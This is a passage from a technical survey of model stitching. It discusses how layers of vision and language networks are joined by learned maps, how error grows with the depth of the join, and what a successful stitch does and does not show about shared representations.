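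MATCHA came first throughout, and its lead over relative depth was largest between models of different families. The lead was around 0.1 on recall but only about 0.01 on token overlap, so relative depth, a fixed rule that needs no computation, does nearly as well on that measure. When two models have the same number of layers, relative depth and counting from the output are the same rule, since both pair layer 13 with layer 13. Their scores still differ by 0.011 on recall and 0.002 on token overlap, which gives an idea of how much the scores vary for reasons unrelated to layer choice.

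The relative-depth baseline and Command-V pair layers by the same formula, but the baseline uses MATCHA's shared map and Command-V fits a separate regression for each pair. At equal depth, changing only the map changed recall by 0.186, more than MATCHA gained by learning the pairing. A likely reason is the small training set. Its thousand prompts are fewer than the dimensions of most of these layers, so separate regressions can fit them almost perfectly and still generalize badly, whereas a shared map learns from every layer of every prompt.

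The poor results for CKA and optimal transport are also partly due to how the baselines use them. The CKA baseline weights the source layers by a softmax over their scores instead of picking the layer with the highest score. Since CKA lies between 0 and 1, the best source layer gets at most 2.7 times the weight of the worst, so the result is close to an average of the whole network. Optimal transport can only combine neurons with positive weights, so it cannot subtract one from another. This suits the residual stream badly because its individual axes have no special role.

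Averaged over prompts, MATCHA's weights fall mostly on source layers at a similar relative depth to the receiving layer, spread across several adjacent layers. When the two models differ in depth, the weights shift away from equal relative depth around the middle layers. Pairs with Gemma-2-2B show a less clear pattern and lower scores.

When Sudakov and colleagues restricted each receiving layer to its most heavily weighted source layer, retrieval became substantially worse. Allowing several source layers helped, but no restricted version matched the full blend. However, they seem to have applied this restriction after training, so a shared map trained on blends was tested on single layers. The relative-depth baseline is the fairer comparison because it used single layers from the start, and its recall is 0.09 to 0.12 lower than the full blend's. Even this gap may overstate the loss from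 using one layer, because the baseline's layer is set by a formula and may not be the best one.

A band also doesn't mean that the computation of one layer is scattered over several layers of the other model. With $h_0$ for the embedding and $u_k$ for what layer $k$ adds to the residual stream, a blend with weights $\alpha_i$ equals

$$\sum_i \alpha_i h_i = h_0 + \sum_k \Big(\sum_{i \geq k}\alpha_i\Big)\,u_k .$$

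A blend of layers 15, 16 and 17 with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 contains all updates up to layer 15 in full, three quarters of layer 16's update and one quarter of layer 17's. It still cuts off at about layer 16, but gradually. MATCHA's rescaling changes the effective weights but not the principle. A narrow band of layers is therefore compatible with the two models reaching the same point at slightly different speeds for different kinds of information.

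MATCHA's weights vary from prompt to prompt, and this contributes a good part of its accuracy. Sudakov and colleagues trained two versions, each with one fixed table of weights for all prompts, and both did worse on all the retrieval measures. From Llama-3.1-8B to Gemma-2-2B, the squared error on validation prompts was 0.086 for the full method and 0.105 for either fixed table. They take this as a sign that the correspondence between layers itself depends on the input, which would fit the differences between kinds of text that Wolfram and Schein observed. But the variable weights may merely make the map more flexible, letting it treat prompts differently even where the same layers correspond.

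## How does depth affect whether a map can be learned?

Pairing layers by relative depth works nearly as well as more elaborate methods, but it doesn't determine which depth to use. Two 24-layer networks, for example, can be joined after layer 2 or after layer 22. The first experiments suggested that maps were easier to learn at early layers, but a 2026 study of much larger vision models found that early layers were the hardest.

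### Early layers as interchangeable parts

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, used AlexNet as the receiving network. It is an image classifier with five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They replaced its first layers with those of three networks of similar design. One of these had also learned from ImageNet, one from Places (photographs of scenes), and one from a mixture of the two. A linear map joined the halves, and it learned from ImageNet pictures and labels, so this was task training. AlexNet alone misclassifies 43% of the validation images. The stitched networks had these error rates:

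| Join after | Source trained on ImageNet | Source trained on both | Source trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Layer 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| Layer 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| Layer 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| Layer 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

After the first layer, the source network's training data made no difference. After the fifth, performance dropped by 22 points with the Places network as the source and by 7 with the ImageNet network. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first two layers hold a generic code for images and that the fifth is more specific to the task.

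Bansal and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer architectures and found little loss at any depth. They joined pairs of networks that differed only in their starting weights, including a ResNet with 164 layers and a vision transformer with 12 blocks. On CIFAR-10, the error rose by at most about 3 points. They also joined ResNet-50 networks that had learned their features without labels to one trained with labels, and lost at most about 5 points of accuracy on ImageNet. The first half of a network was as good as a properly trained network's even when the network had learned only to tell animals from objects, or when half its training labels had been replaced at random.

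Two findings in this older work fit less well with the idea that early features are generic. Bansal and colleagues found that the early layers of an untrained network could also be stitched with little loss of accuracy, so an easy join near the input may show only that the source network has not yet changed the image much. And when Csiszárik and colleagues joined copies of ResNet-20, they got the worst result right after the first convolutional layer, where the stitched network kept 80% of the receiving network's accuracy.

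### Large vision models joined at six depths

Mai and colleagues stitched DINOv2 and SigLIP2 together after the same layer in both, at six depths from layer 2 to layer 22. The map was a two-layer network applied to each image patch separately. The task was to sort satellite photographs into 62 categories, such as airfield, port and hospital, with 230 training images and 26 test images per category. Neither model had learned this task, so each stitched network needed a new linear classifier on top. The same kind of classifier scores 46.7% on unmodified DINOv2 and 53.5% on unmodified SigLIP2.

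Besides plain task training, they tried two ways of preparing the map before task training began. One was layer matching. The other was final-feature matching, which runs the mapped activation through the rest of the receiving network and compares what comes out:

$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}_x \,\big\| g_{>j}(T(f_{\leq i}(x))) - g(x) \big\|^2 ,$$

where $g$ here stops at the last features, before any classifier. Like layer matching, it needs no labels. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

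| Direction and preparation | Layer 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2, none | 25.1 | 39.4 | 52.6 | 62.3 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2, layer matching | 33.1 | 57.8 | 59.3 | 67.3 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2, final-feature matching | 51.7 | 59.8 | 61.1 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2, none | 38.7 | 50.7 | 58.3 | 64.4 | 70.4 | 70.1 |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2, layer matching | 35.8 | 51.8 | 59.2 | 69.4 | 70.2 | 72.1 |
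| SigLIP2 → DINOv2, final-feature matching | 53.8 | 53.8 | 61.9 | 69.6 | 70.4 | 72.2 |

(Elsewhere the paper reports 55.8 and 59.3 for the third row at layers 6 and 10.)

At layer 2, task training alone reached 25.1%, less than half of SigLIP2's score without a map. Preparing the same map with final-feature matching doubled the result to 51.7%. A map of this form could therefore perform much better than the one produced by task training from a random start. Someone who had tried only task training would have concluded that the early layers of the two models are incompatible.

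Preparation by layer matching helped much less at layer 2, and in one direction it did slightly worse than no preparation. From layer 14 on, it came close to final-feature matching in most cases.

### How an error at the join grows

A map never reproduces the receiving activation exactly. Let $\delta$ be its error at the join, after layer $j$ of a receiving network with $L$ layers. If the error is small, what arrives at the end is approximately

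$$J\delta, \qquad J = J_L J_{L-1} \cdots J_{j+1},$$

where the matrix $J_k$ describes how layer $k$ responds to small changes in its input. Suppose every layer enlarges errors by 10%. With 20 layers still to go, the error grows by a factor of $1.1^{20} \approx 6.7$. With 2 layers to go, it grows by only $1.1^2 \approx 1.2$. A map that is good enough for a late join can be far too crude for an early one.

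This matches what Mai and colleagues found when mapping SigLIP2 to DINOv2. Layer matching reduced the error at the join to the order of 0.001 at every depth, but the error in the final features was much larger, especially for early joins.

A constant gain per layer is a simplification, and measurements in other transformers show that the gain varies with depth. *Later Is Better (2026)* disturbed a 12-layer vision transformer by reducing its number of image patches. Disturbances in the first four layers grew far more than those in the last four. The difference was smallest on ordinary images and larger on images unlike the training data. This is a concern for stitching, because mapped activations may also be unlike any the receiving network has processed. In a language model, *Chaos in reason* (2026) found that a small disturbance grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level through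 the middle and shrank in the last ones. In such a model, joining after layer 2 rather than layer 8 would make a large difference, but joining a third rather than half of the way up would make a much smaller one.

*Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (2026) instead assumes that a disturbance of a given size relative to the activation has the same relative effect on the output wherever it enters. Total error then grows with depth because a deeper network has more places where errors enter. A stitched network has only one such place, the join, so on this assumption the join's position would not matter, provided the map has the same relative error at every layer.

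Layer matching counts errors in direction and length equally, but they can affect later layers differently even when they are the same size. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) changed either the direction or the length of a language model's activations, moving them the same distance in both cases. Changes in direction grew 24.8 times by the final layer, while changes in length grew 7.8 times, partly because the network repeatedly rescales its activations to a standard length.

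### Why final-feature matching helps

Layer matching minimizes the average of $\|\delta\|^2$, and final-feature matching approximately minimizes the average of $\|J\delta\|^2$. If the frozen layers enlarge errors 6.7 times in one direction and halve them in another, an error of 0.01 becomes 0.067 or 0.005, depending on its direction. Final-feature matching moves the error towards directions that the frozen layers shrink. In the experiment, the two methods left about equally small errors at the join, but final-feature matching produced a much smaller error in the final features.

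The two objectives can have different solutions only if the receiving network's sensitivity, $J$, varies between inputs, the errors are too large for the approximation, or the map is too limited to fit every direction at once. Otherwise they have the same solution, because the best prediction of an activation $v$ in squared error also gives the best prediction of $Jv$. Csiszárik and colleagues deliberately limited the map to 4, 8 or 16 directions, and task training did clearly better than layer matching with the same number.

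Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, proposed a similar method called functional latent alignment. It compares the stitched network with the receiving network at every layer from the join to the second-to-last layer, dividing each error by the size of the activation at that layer. They consider layer matching too strict and task training too lenient, because task training only requires the right answer, however the network computes it.

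### The training signal on its way back

A second difficulty in task training with early joins is that the correction computed at the output must pass back through all the frozen layers to reach the map. Mai and colleagues suggest that it weakens on the way. At first this seems to contradict the growth of errors, because the correction travels back through the transpose of the same matrix $J$, which stretches and shrinks by the same factors.

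Errors can also grow along one direction while shrinking along another. Suppose each layer multiplies errors by 1.1 along the first and by 0.9 along the second. Over the 20 layers after an early join, the factors become 6.7 and 0.12, a 55-fold difference. Over the 2 layers after a late join, they become 1.21 and 0.81, a 1.5-fold difference. The curvature of a squared-error loss varies with the square of these factors, so it is about 3,000 times greater along the first direction than along the second for the early join, but only about twice as great for the late one. For the early join, a training step small enough to be stable along the first direction therefore makes almost no progress along the second.

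But final-feature matching sends its signal back through the same layers, and it succeeded at layer 2, so the length of the path can't be the whole problem. The two objectives also provide different amounts of supervision per image. Task training supplies one label out of 62, through a single pooled vector, while final-feature matching supplies a target vector for each of 576 patches. Task training could plausibly have failed because a weak signal passed through a badly conditioned path, or because the map overfit, having only 14,260 labelled images to learn from. Test accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

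How well a map trains also depends on where training starts. Csiszárik and colleagues trained a map 50 times from random values and 50 times from the least-squares solution. Some of the runs from random values got stuck at poor solutions, while those from the least-squares solution consistently did well.

### The same map inside one network

A stitched network could score well simply because it contains a trainable part that the original models lack. To check this, Mai and colleagues put the same map at the same depth into a single network, so that DINOv2's first layers feed its later layers. They trained it the same way, with final-feature matching first. *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (2026), a study of two six-block transformers that classify sprays of particles from collisions, includes the same control at five depths.

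The results for satellite photographs are below. In each column heading, the network before the arrow supplies the first layers and the one after it supplies the rest. CLIP is an older model from OpenAI that learned from images with captions.

| Join after layer | DINOv2 → DINOv2 | SigLIP2 → SigLIP2 | DINOv2 → SigLIP2 | SigLIP2 → DINOv2 | CLIP → CLIP | CLIP → DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
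| 6 | 41.5 | 50.5 | 59.8 | 53.8 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| 14 | 59.7 | 62.0 | 68.0 | 69.6 | 63.1 | 65.8 |
| 18 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 70.4 | 59.6 | 63.3 |
| 22 | 69.9 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 72.2 | 60.7 | 64.0 |

When a map joins a network to itself, there is no mismatch to overcome, because passing the activation through unchanged would be a perfect map. Accuracy in these controls still rises with depth, by 28 points for DINOv2 and 18 for SigLIP2 between layers 6 and 22. The stitched networks gain 12 and 18 points over the same range. Most of the advantage of late joins in this experiment is therefore unrelated to how compatible the two networks are. A trainable map near the top adapts the features to satellite photographs, much as fine-tuning would, which is presumably why both controls end up far above the unmodified models' 46.7% and 53.5%.

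Results without that adaptation support this reading. When the map was trained only to match final features, and labels were used only to fit the classifier, accuracy from DINOv2 to SigLIP2 was 51.4% at layer 2 and 54.7% at layer 22. From SigLIP2 to DINOv2, it was 46.4% and 50.8%. With layer matching alone, accuracy from SigLIP2 to DINOv2 rose sharply, from 29.9% at layer 2 to 47.2% at layer 22, as expected from error growth. From DINOv2 to SigLIP2, depth had no such effect, with accuracies of 49.4% and 48.2%.

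Mai and colleagues also take the stitched networks' lead over the controls as evidence that stitching combines the strengths of two models. At layer 22, the stitched networks lead the better control by 1.9 and 2.3 points, or 31 and 37 of the 1,612 test images. Based on their counts of which images each network got right, a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% to 4% of the time if the networks were equally good. This estimate doesn't account for variation between training runs. The lead at layer 6 looks more impressive but is harder to interpret, because both controls score below the unmodified models there. Inserting and training the map made the controls worse, and therefore easier to beat.

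Accuracy does not always increase with depth. With CLIP as the source, it peaked at layer 14 and then fell, and at the later joins the stitched network did worse than DINOv2 with the same map. A later join leaves more of the computation to the source, and a receiving network with two layers left can't recover information that a weaker source has discarded.

### Why the older and newer results disagree

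Mai and colleagues suspect that early layers hold features specific to a model's training, such as low-level visual detail in DINOv2 and features tied to text in SigLIP2, while deep layers hold more transferable ones. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded nearly the opposite. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict, and the older results allow a partial test of each.

DINOv2 and SigLIP2 were trained on different data, which should have hurt joins at late layers. In Lenc and Vedaldi's experiment, different training data did no harm at the first layer and the most harm at the fifth. Csiszárik and colleagues also joined a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on photographs of celebrities' faces, and lost surprisingly little accuracy.

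DINOv2 and SigLIP2 also had different training objectives. Bansal and colleagues joined networks trained with labels to networks trained without them, and this worked at every depth. But their networks had seen the same images, and none had learned from text, so this is a weak test of whether different objectives matter. Architecture is an unlikely cause, since their 12-block vision transformers stitched well with a purely linear map, and DINOv2 and SigLIP2 are both vision transformers of the same size.

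The number of frozen layers above a map can't by itself determine whether the map can be learned. An early join in a ResNet-164 worked, even though it leaves far more layers above the map than an early join in a 24-layer transformer. However, the amount by which each layer enlarges errors may differ between these architectures, and none of these studies measured it in both.

The single-network control is the best evidence here because it removes every difference in data, objective and architecture, yet accuracy at layer 6 is still low. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from something the control shares with the stitched networks, most likely the task. In the older studies, the receiving network had already learned the task, so the map only had to restore activations that the network could use. The satellite task was new to both models. It also had far less labelled data, with 230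 images per category against 5,000 in CIFAR-10. None of these studies varied only the number of labels available to the map, so this explanation is untested.

Older work also had trouble with one objective, but in the later layers. Lenc and Vedaldi trained maps within AlexNet to undo turning an image upside down. Up to the second layer, layer matching did about as well as task training and needed fewer examples. From the third layer on, task training gave much lower classification error, although layer matching reproduced the activations more closely. So the objective that fails at a given depth depends on the task and the network. A failed map is weak evidence of incompatibility until someone has tried another objective, a better starting point and the single-network control.

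### Map capacity and unequal widths

A more flexible map can partly make up for the difficulty of joining networks at an early layer, as the two-layer network did at layer 2 when mapping from DINOv2 to SigLIP2. But for convolutional networks that differed only in their starting weights, Bansal and colleagues found that the error barely changed when they let the map combine neighbouring positions in the image, up to a 9-by-9 window.

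The two layers need not be equally wide. An affine map from $d_f$ to $d_g$ numbers is a rectangular matrix plus a shift, and its output can vary in at most $\min(d_f, d_g)$ directions. For example, the output of a map from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium can vary in at most 768 directions, although the receiving layer has 1,024 dimensions. This limit matters only if the receiving layer's activations vary in more than 768 directions.

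Bansal and colleagues stitched together ResNet-18 networks with a quarter, one and two times the standard width. A network improved when its early layers came from a wider network and got worse when they came from a narrower one. The rank limit could contribute to this, but narrower networks are also less accurate, so their layers may be less useful. When Csiszárik and colleagues widened both networks, the stitched network came closer to the receiving network's own accuracy.

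### Choosing the join by similarity

If the best depth varies with the networks and the task, it would help to predict it without training a map for every candidate. Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *KLAS*, do this in order to build networks of intermediate size out of a small and a large one. They attach a linear classifier to every block of both networks and train all of these probes together for a few passes over the data. The probe after block $i$ of the source gives a probability for each class, $P^f_i(x)$, and the receiving network's probes give $P^g_j(x)$. The score for a join is

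$$\Gamma(i,j) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^f_i(x)\,\|\,P^g_j(x)\big)}{\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^g_j(x)\,\|\,P^g_{j+1}(x)\big)},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Lower scores are better. The numerator is small if the two blocks support similar predictions. The denominator is large if the first receiving block after the join changes the predictions a lot, which Sanyal and colleagues take as a sign that it can absorb a mismatch.

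KLAS scored 0.895 on Swin, a family of vision transformers, measured by the area under the curve of accuracy against compute. SN-Net, an earlier method that pairs blocks by position and joins only models of neighbouring size, scored 0.835. Selecting joins by CKA gave 0.812, and selecting them by how well a linear regression fits gave 0.764.

Most of KLAS's gain over SN-Net came from which networks it joined rather than which layers. KLAS joined the smallest Swin model directly to the largest, while SN-Net went through the middle one. When Sanyal and colleagues made KLAS use the same pairs of networks as SN-Net, its score fell to 0.842, and 28 of its 38 joins were the same as SN-Net's. Choosing layers by position was again hard to improve on, as it was for the language models in the previous section.

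KLAS is probably less reliable for early joins. Linear probes near the input can extract little about the class, so the predictions from any two early blocks will tend to look alike whether or not the blocks hold the same information. KLAS also picks its joins without any fine-tuning, but Sanyal and colleagues measured how good those joins were only after fine-tuning the stitched network, for 50 epochs in their main experiments. In an experiment on labelling the regions of an image, the fine-tuning changed the weights of the joined networks. That is fine for building an efficient classifier, but interpretability requires the source network to stay unchanged. A join that works only after both networks have adjusted to each other doesn't show where a map between the original two would succeed.

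## If one network can run on another's activations, are the two layers alike?

Two layers may represent quite different things even if a stitched network that joins them classifies images as well as the receiving network does alone, with both networks fixed and an affine map between them. Early stitching studies took such results as evidence that the layers were alike, but they mainly joined layers at the same position in networks of the same design. Later studies joined layers that nobody expected to be alike, and many of those stitched networks also worked.

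### Joining every layer to every other

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10. Each network had four stages with one or two blocks per stage, which gave 10 to 18 layers. For all 256 ordered pairs of networks, they joined every block of the source network to every block of the receiving network with a map trained on the class labels. Where the two layers divided the image into grids of different sizes, the map also resized the grid.

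They expected each source layer to fit one or two receiving layers at a similar depth. Instead, a source layer could feed every receiving layer at its own relative depth or earlier. With a source of length $I$ and a receiving network of length $J$, joining source layer $i$ to receiving layer $j$ gave high accuracy whenever

$$\frac{j}{J} \leq \frac{i}{I}.$$

These stitched networks reached about 90% accuracy, close to that of the original networks. Networks that joined an early source layer to a late receiving layer did badly. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 showed the same pattern in both directions.

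As controls, Hernandez and colleagues repeated the joins with one of the two networks untrained. Accuracy was low almost everywhere, so the map was not doing the classification by itself. The exceptions were joins near the output with an untrained receiving network, and joins near the input with an untrained source, where the map could undo the little processing the source had done.

Early-to-late joins fail because they skip the computation in between, which an affine map can't replace. Hernandez and colleagues gave two explanations for why late-to-early joins succeed. The first is that late layers may keep more detail about the image than researchers usually assume, or that the detail may not matter because the class alone is enough for a right answer. The second, which they called the hacking hypothesis, is that the map produces activations that differ from the receiving layer's own but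 still lead to the right class.

To test the hacking hypothesis, they compared each task-trained map with a map trained by layer matching. They expected a map that tricks the receiving network to have an error many orders of magnitude larger than the layer-matched map's. For joins at corresponding positions, the task-trained maps' average squared error was about 3 to 300 times as large, depending on the group of comparisons, and they concluded that this didn't settle the question. Squared error is a weak test of the hypothesis anyway, because an error's effect depends on its direction as well as its size.

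They also mapped activations from each depth back to the network's input and looked at the resulting pictures, which lost detail with depth but showed no sign of a trick. The loss of detail counts somewhat against the idea that late layers keep all of it. The other two ideas are compatible with each other. If a source layer has kept only the class, the map has to make up the rest of the activation, and the result will probably not look like a natural activation.

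### Layers that fit other layers better than themselves

Balogh and Jelasity trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and used them to evaluate several ways of comparing layers with two tests. The first was the layer-identification test described earlier, in which each layer of one network should be most similar to the layer at the same position in another. The second test, which should be easier, requires each layer to be most similar to itself among the layers of its own network.

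The table shows how often each method picked the right layer. Layer matching appears twice because it can rank layers by the stitched network's accuracy or by the squared error of the map.

| Method | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet-18 | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task training | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Layer matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
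| Layer matching, by error | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19.2% | 18.3% |
| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

With task training, a layer often scored as more similar to some other layer than to itself. When a map joins a layer to itself, leaving the activations unchanged reproduces the original network exactly, and Balogh and Jelasity started training from that solution. Many of the other joins also reached nearly full accuracy, so tiny differences probably decided which one ranked first. The failure is therefore better evidence that the score is close to its maximum for most pairs of layers than that it ranks them wrongly.

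The other methods' perfect results within one network are unimpressive, because identical activations get the best possible score by construction. Between two ResNets, layer-matching error identified layers almost as well as CKA. It scored much higher than the 45% that linear regression got in Kornblith and colleagues' earlier test on a plain ten-layer network.

Between two vision transformers, every method identified fewer than 40% of the layers. PWCCA's results are exactly 1 in 8 and 1 in 12, which is what it would get by always choosing the same layer. Every score had passed on the transformer that Kornblith and colleagues tested, so the failure doesn't extend to all transformers. A likely reason for the failure is that blocks resemble one another more in a vision transformer than in a ResNet. When blocks are this similar, the highest score is weak evidence that one layer is a better match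 than its neighbours.

### Activations that the receiving network never produces

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that task training does well by producing off-distribution activations, which are unlike any that the receiving layer produces itself. To check, they built a detector for each receiving layer.

A detector is a separate classifier that takes the layer's activations as input. It first learns to predict the image's class from real activations. For an activation $a$ and class scores $z_k(a)$, its energy is

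$$E(a) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k(a)},$$

which is low when at least one class scores high. In a second round of training, the detector also receives activations that the same layer produces for a large collection of unrelated pictures. Training now pushes the energy below −25 for activations from CIFAR-like images and above −7 for those from the unrelated pictures.

Balogh and Jelasity then applied the detector to mapped activations. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen mapped activation has higher energy than a randomly chosen real one. A probability of 0.5 means that energy separates the two no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates them completely.

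For task training, many of the values were close to 1, including those of joins with excellent accuracy. The exceptions were early layers joined to themselves or to their counterparts in another network. In the transformers and the later part of the ResNets, even corresponding layers received off-distribution activations. This also happened in a ResNet modified to give all layers grids of equal size, which rules out resizing as the cause.

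Layer matching, by contrast, gave high accuracy only when the mapped activations passed as real. So task training succeeded at distant layers by finding off-distribution activations that happened to work, rather than by bringing the mapped activations closer to real ones. This supports the hacking hypothesis much more directly than the comparison of squared errors did.

Complete separation shows that the detector can always tell a mapped activation from a real one, but it doesn't show how far apart they are or whether the difference matters. Researchers often alter activations to learn what they do, and this also tends to produce off-distribution activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless departures from pernicious ones. A departure is harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect later layers, and pernicious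 if it produces the expected behaviour through a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that there is no ground truth for telling the two apart in a real network, because nobody knows which successes come about for the right reason.

### Colour patches, birdsong and noise

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built cases where they knew what information each network used. They added coloured backgrounds to MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They trained one ResNet-18 to recognize the digit while the colour varied at random, and another to recognize the colour while the digit varied at random.

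The map was trained on images in which every digit had its own colour, so either cue gave the right answer. The digit network alone scored 97.8% on these images. The stitched network scored 99.9% when the colour network was the source and the join came before the first block. By the usual standard, the two networks count as fully compatible, even though one recognizes colours and the other recognizes shapes.

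But the images still contained digits, and some shape information could have passed through the colour network. Smith and colleagues therefore took a source network trained on plain patches of colour and a receiving network trained on greyscale digits. They trained and tested the map only on colour patches, which contained no digits. The digit network scores 99.0% on its own task, and the stitched network scored 100% at every join.

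They then ran the test without a source network. For each of the ten classes, they drew one random vector the size of the receiving layer's input and made 6,000 training examples by adding a little noise to that vector. A map from these examples into the digit network also reached the digit network's own accuracy.

The last two experiments depart from the usual procedure because the map learns from labels that pair red with one digit and green with another. The stitched network therefore classifies colours, or clusters of noise, using outputs that once stood for digits. This is a fair objection to calling the networks similar, but the experiments are meant to show that this change can't be detected from the stitched network's accuracy.

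Smith and colleagues did similar experiments with ResNet-50, a larger classifier. Stylized ImageNet alters the textures in ImageNet images, which forces a network to rely on shape. The birdsong network classifies ten kinds of bird from spectrograms, or pictures of sound. The map was trained on images from the source network's task, except in the noise row. The last column gives the receiving network's accuracy without a map. This is its accuracy on its own task, except in the first row, where it is its accuracy on ImageNet images. All figures are percentages.

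| Source → receiving network | Before block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final linear layer | Receiving network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Stylized ImageNet | 58.4 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized ImageNet → ImageNet | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet, 10 classes → birdsong | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
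| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

The last join is weak evidence about the receiving network. Only a linear layer remains after it, so the stitched network is almost the whole source network with a new classifier on top. The 74.3% in the first row is close to the ImageNet network's own 76.1%. In the second row, the source network limits accuracy, since the Stylized network gets only 56.2% on stylized images by itself. The noise row is the most informative, because noise contains no images or learned features, yet it works from the third block on.

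Autoencoders gave similar results. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short vector, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that vector. Smith and colleagues joined an encoder trained on pictures of clothing to a decoder trained on digits, and the decoder produced recognizable digits. In one version, they paired each type of clothing with a digit and matched individual images at random. The resulting digits were blurry, presumably because they were averages. In the other, they matched mapped vectors one to one with real digit vectors so as to minimize the total distance, which gave clearer digits. An encoder trained on CIFAR-10 photographs also worked. They judged these results by eye, and a decoder trained only on digits may produce digits from many meaningless vectors.

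### Why clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues believe these joins work because the source activations form well-separated clusters, whatever the clusters represent. A short argument shows why such clusters would be enough.

Let there be $K$ classes, and let the source activations for class $k$ lie close to a centre $c_k$. If the centres are in general position, as random vectors in a large enough space almost always are, some affine map sends them to any $K$ points we choose:

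$$T(c_k) = v_k, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

$v_k$ can be the receiving layer's activation for any one image of class $k$ that the receiving network classifies correctly. If the clusters are tight, the stitch maps every source activation of that class close to $v_k$, and the stitched network classifies nearly every input correctly. This holds whatever the source inputs were and however deep the receiving layer is.

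Such a map needs at most $K - 1$ directions, or nine for ten classes. *Model Alignment Search* found that stitching between small recurrent networks was nearly perfect even when the map could use only two directions. The paper gives the same explanation, that the map has to find only one sufficient activation for each behavioural outcome.

Two further experiments fit this account. When Smith and colleagues spread the noise more widely around each centre, accuracy in a digit network fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. They also stitched a digit network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so the map had to turn each 0 into a 1 and each 1 into a 2. This worked at the later joins, but accuracy fell at the early ones. Shifting the labels amounts to choosing $v_k$ from the next class in the argument above.

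The maps in these experiments had less freedom than the argument allows, because they applied the same matrix at every position of the image grid. This may be why noise failed before the first two blocks of the ImageNet network. In VGG19, a classifier with larger grids, noise also gave very uneven accuracies for receiving networks that had learned colours, ranging from 40% to 80% in the worst case.

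### From a working network to shared information

A working stitched network is evidence that the two layers contain the same information only under several assumptions, and these experiments show where each one fails.

This test assumes that the map only translates between the two networks' representations. Researchers use affine maps and controls with untrained networks to try to ensure this, but the controls' results depend on the data. On CIFAR-10 photographs, untrained sources failed at most joins. On colour patches, Smith and colleagues got 100% accuracy at every join from an untrained source, because the colours stay separate even after passing through random weights. A linear classifier on an untrained ResNet-18 also recognized 83% to 98% of greyscale digits, depending on the layer.

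Later layers can work with off-distribution activations, such as those a mapping produces when it is trained on the task. A trained network has learned what to do with a narrow range of activations, and nothing in its training prevents it from giving confident answers outside that range.

**An activation can look normal without carrying the normal information.** The points $v_k$ in the cluster argument are genuine activations of the receiving network, so a detector that examines them one at a time would not flag them. Yet every photograph of a cat would produce nearly the same activation, which would not encode that photograph's pose, colouring or background. With shifted labels, the activation would also indicate the wrong class.

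**What passes in one direction settles the comparison.** Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, worked out what a successful join establishes. Let $Z_f$ and $Z_g$ be the activations of the source and receiving layers, and $Y$ the label. Suppose that the later layers of the receiving network make the best possible use of $Z_g$, and that the map may be any function. Stitching without loss is then possible exactly when

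$$I(Z_g; Y \mid Z_f) = 0,$$

which means that anyone who knows $Z_f$ learns nothing more about the label from $Z_g$. The source may still hold much more about the label than the receiving layer does. Checking that requires a second map, from the receiving network back to the source.

If the map between layers can be any function, a network's early layers can always feed its later ones, because the skipped layers compute such a function. With affine maps, Hernandez and colleagues found that joins worked from late layers to early ones but not from early to late. So restricting the maps to affine ones can determine which direction works.

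Even if each network can run on the other's activations, this shows only that the two layers hold the same information about the label $Y$. Almudévar and Ortega prove that two layers with the same information about the input are compatible for every task based on that input. But layers that are compatible on one task may still differ in details of the input that the task doesn't need. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also starts from similarity between representations, using their alignment to bound the error after stitching.

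Almudévar and Ortega checked their results on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. When one layer could be reconstructed almost perfectly from the other, the stitched network nearly always kept more than 95% of the original accuracy. But many pairs kept that much accuracy even when the reconstruction was poor. They compared only networks of the same general type and didn't test any transformers.

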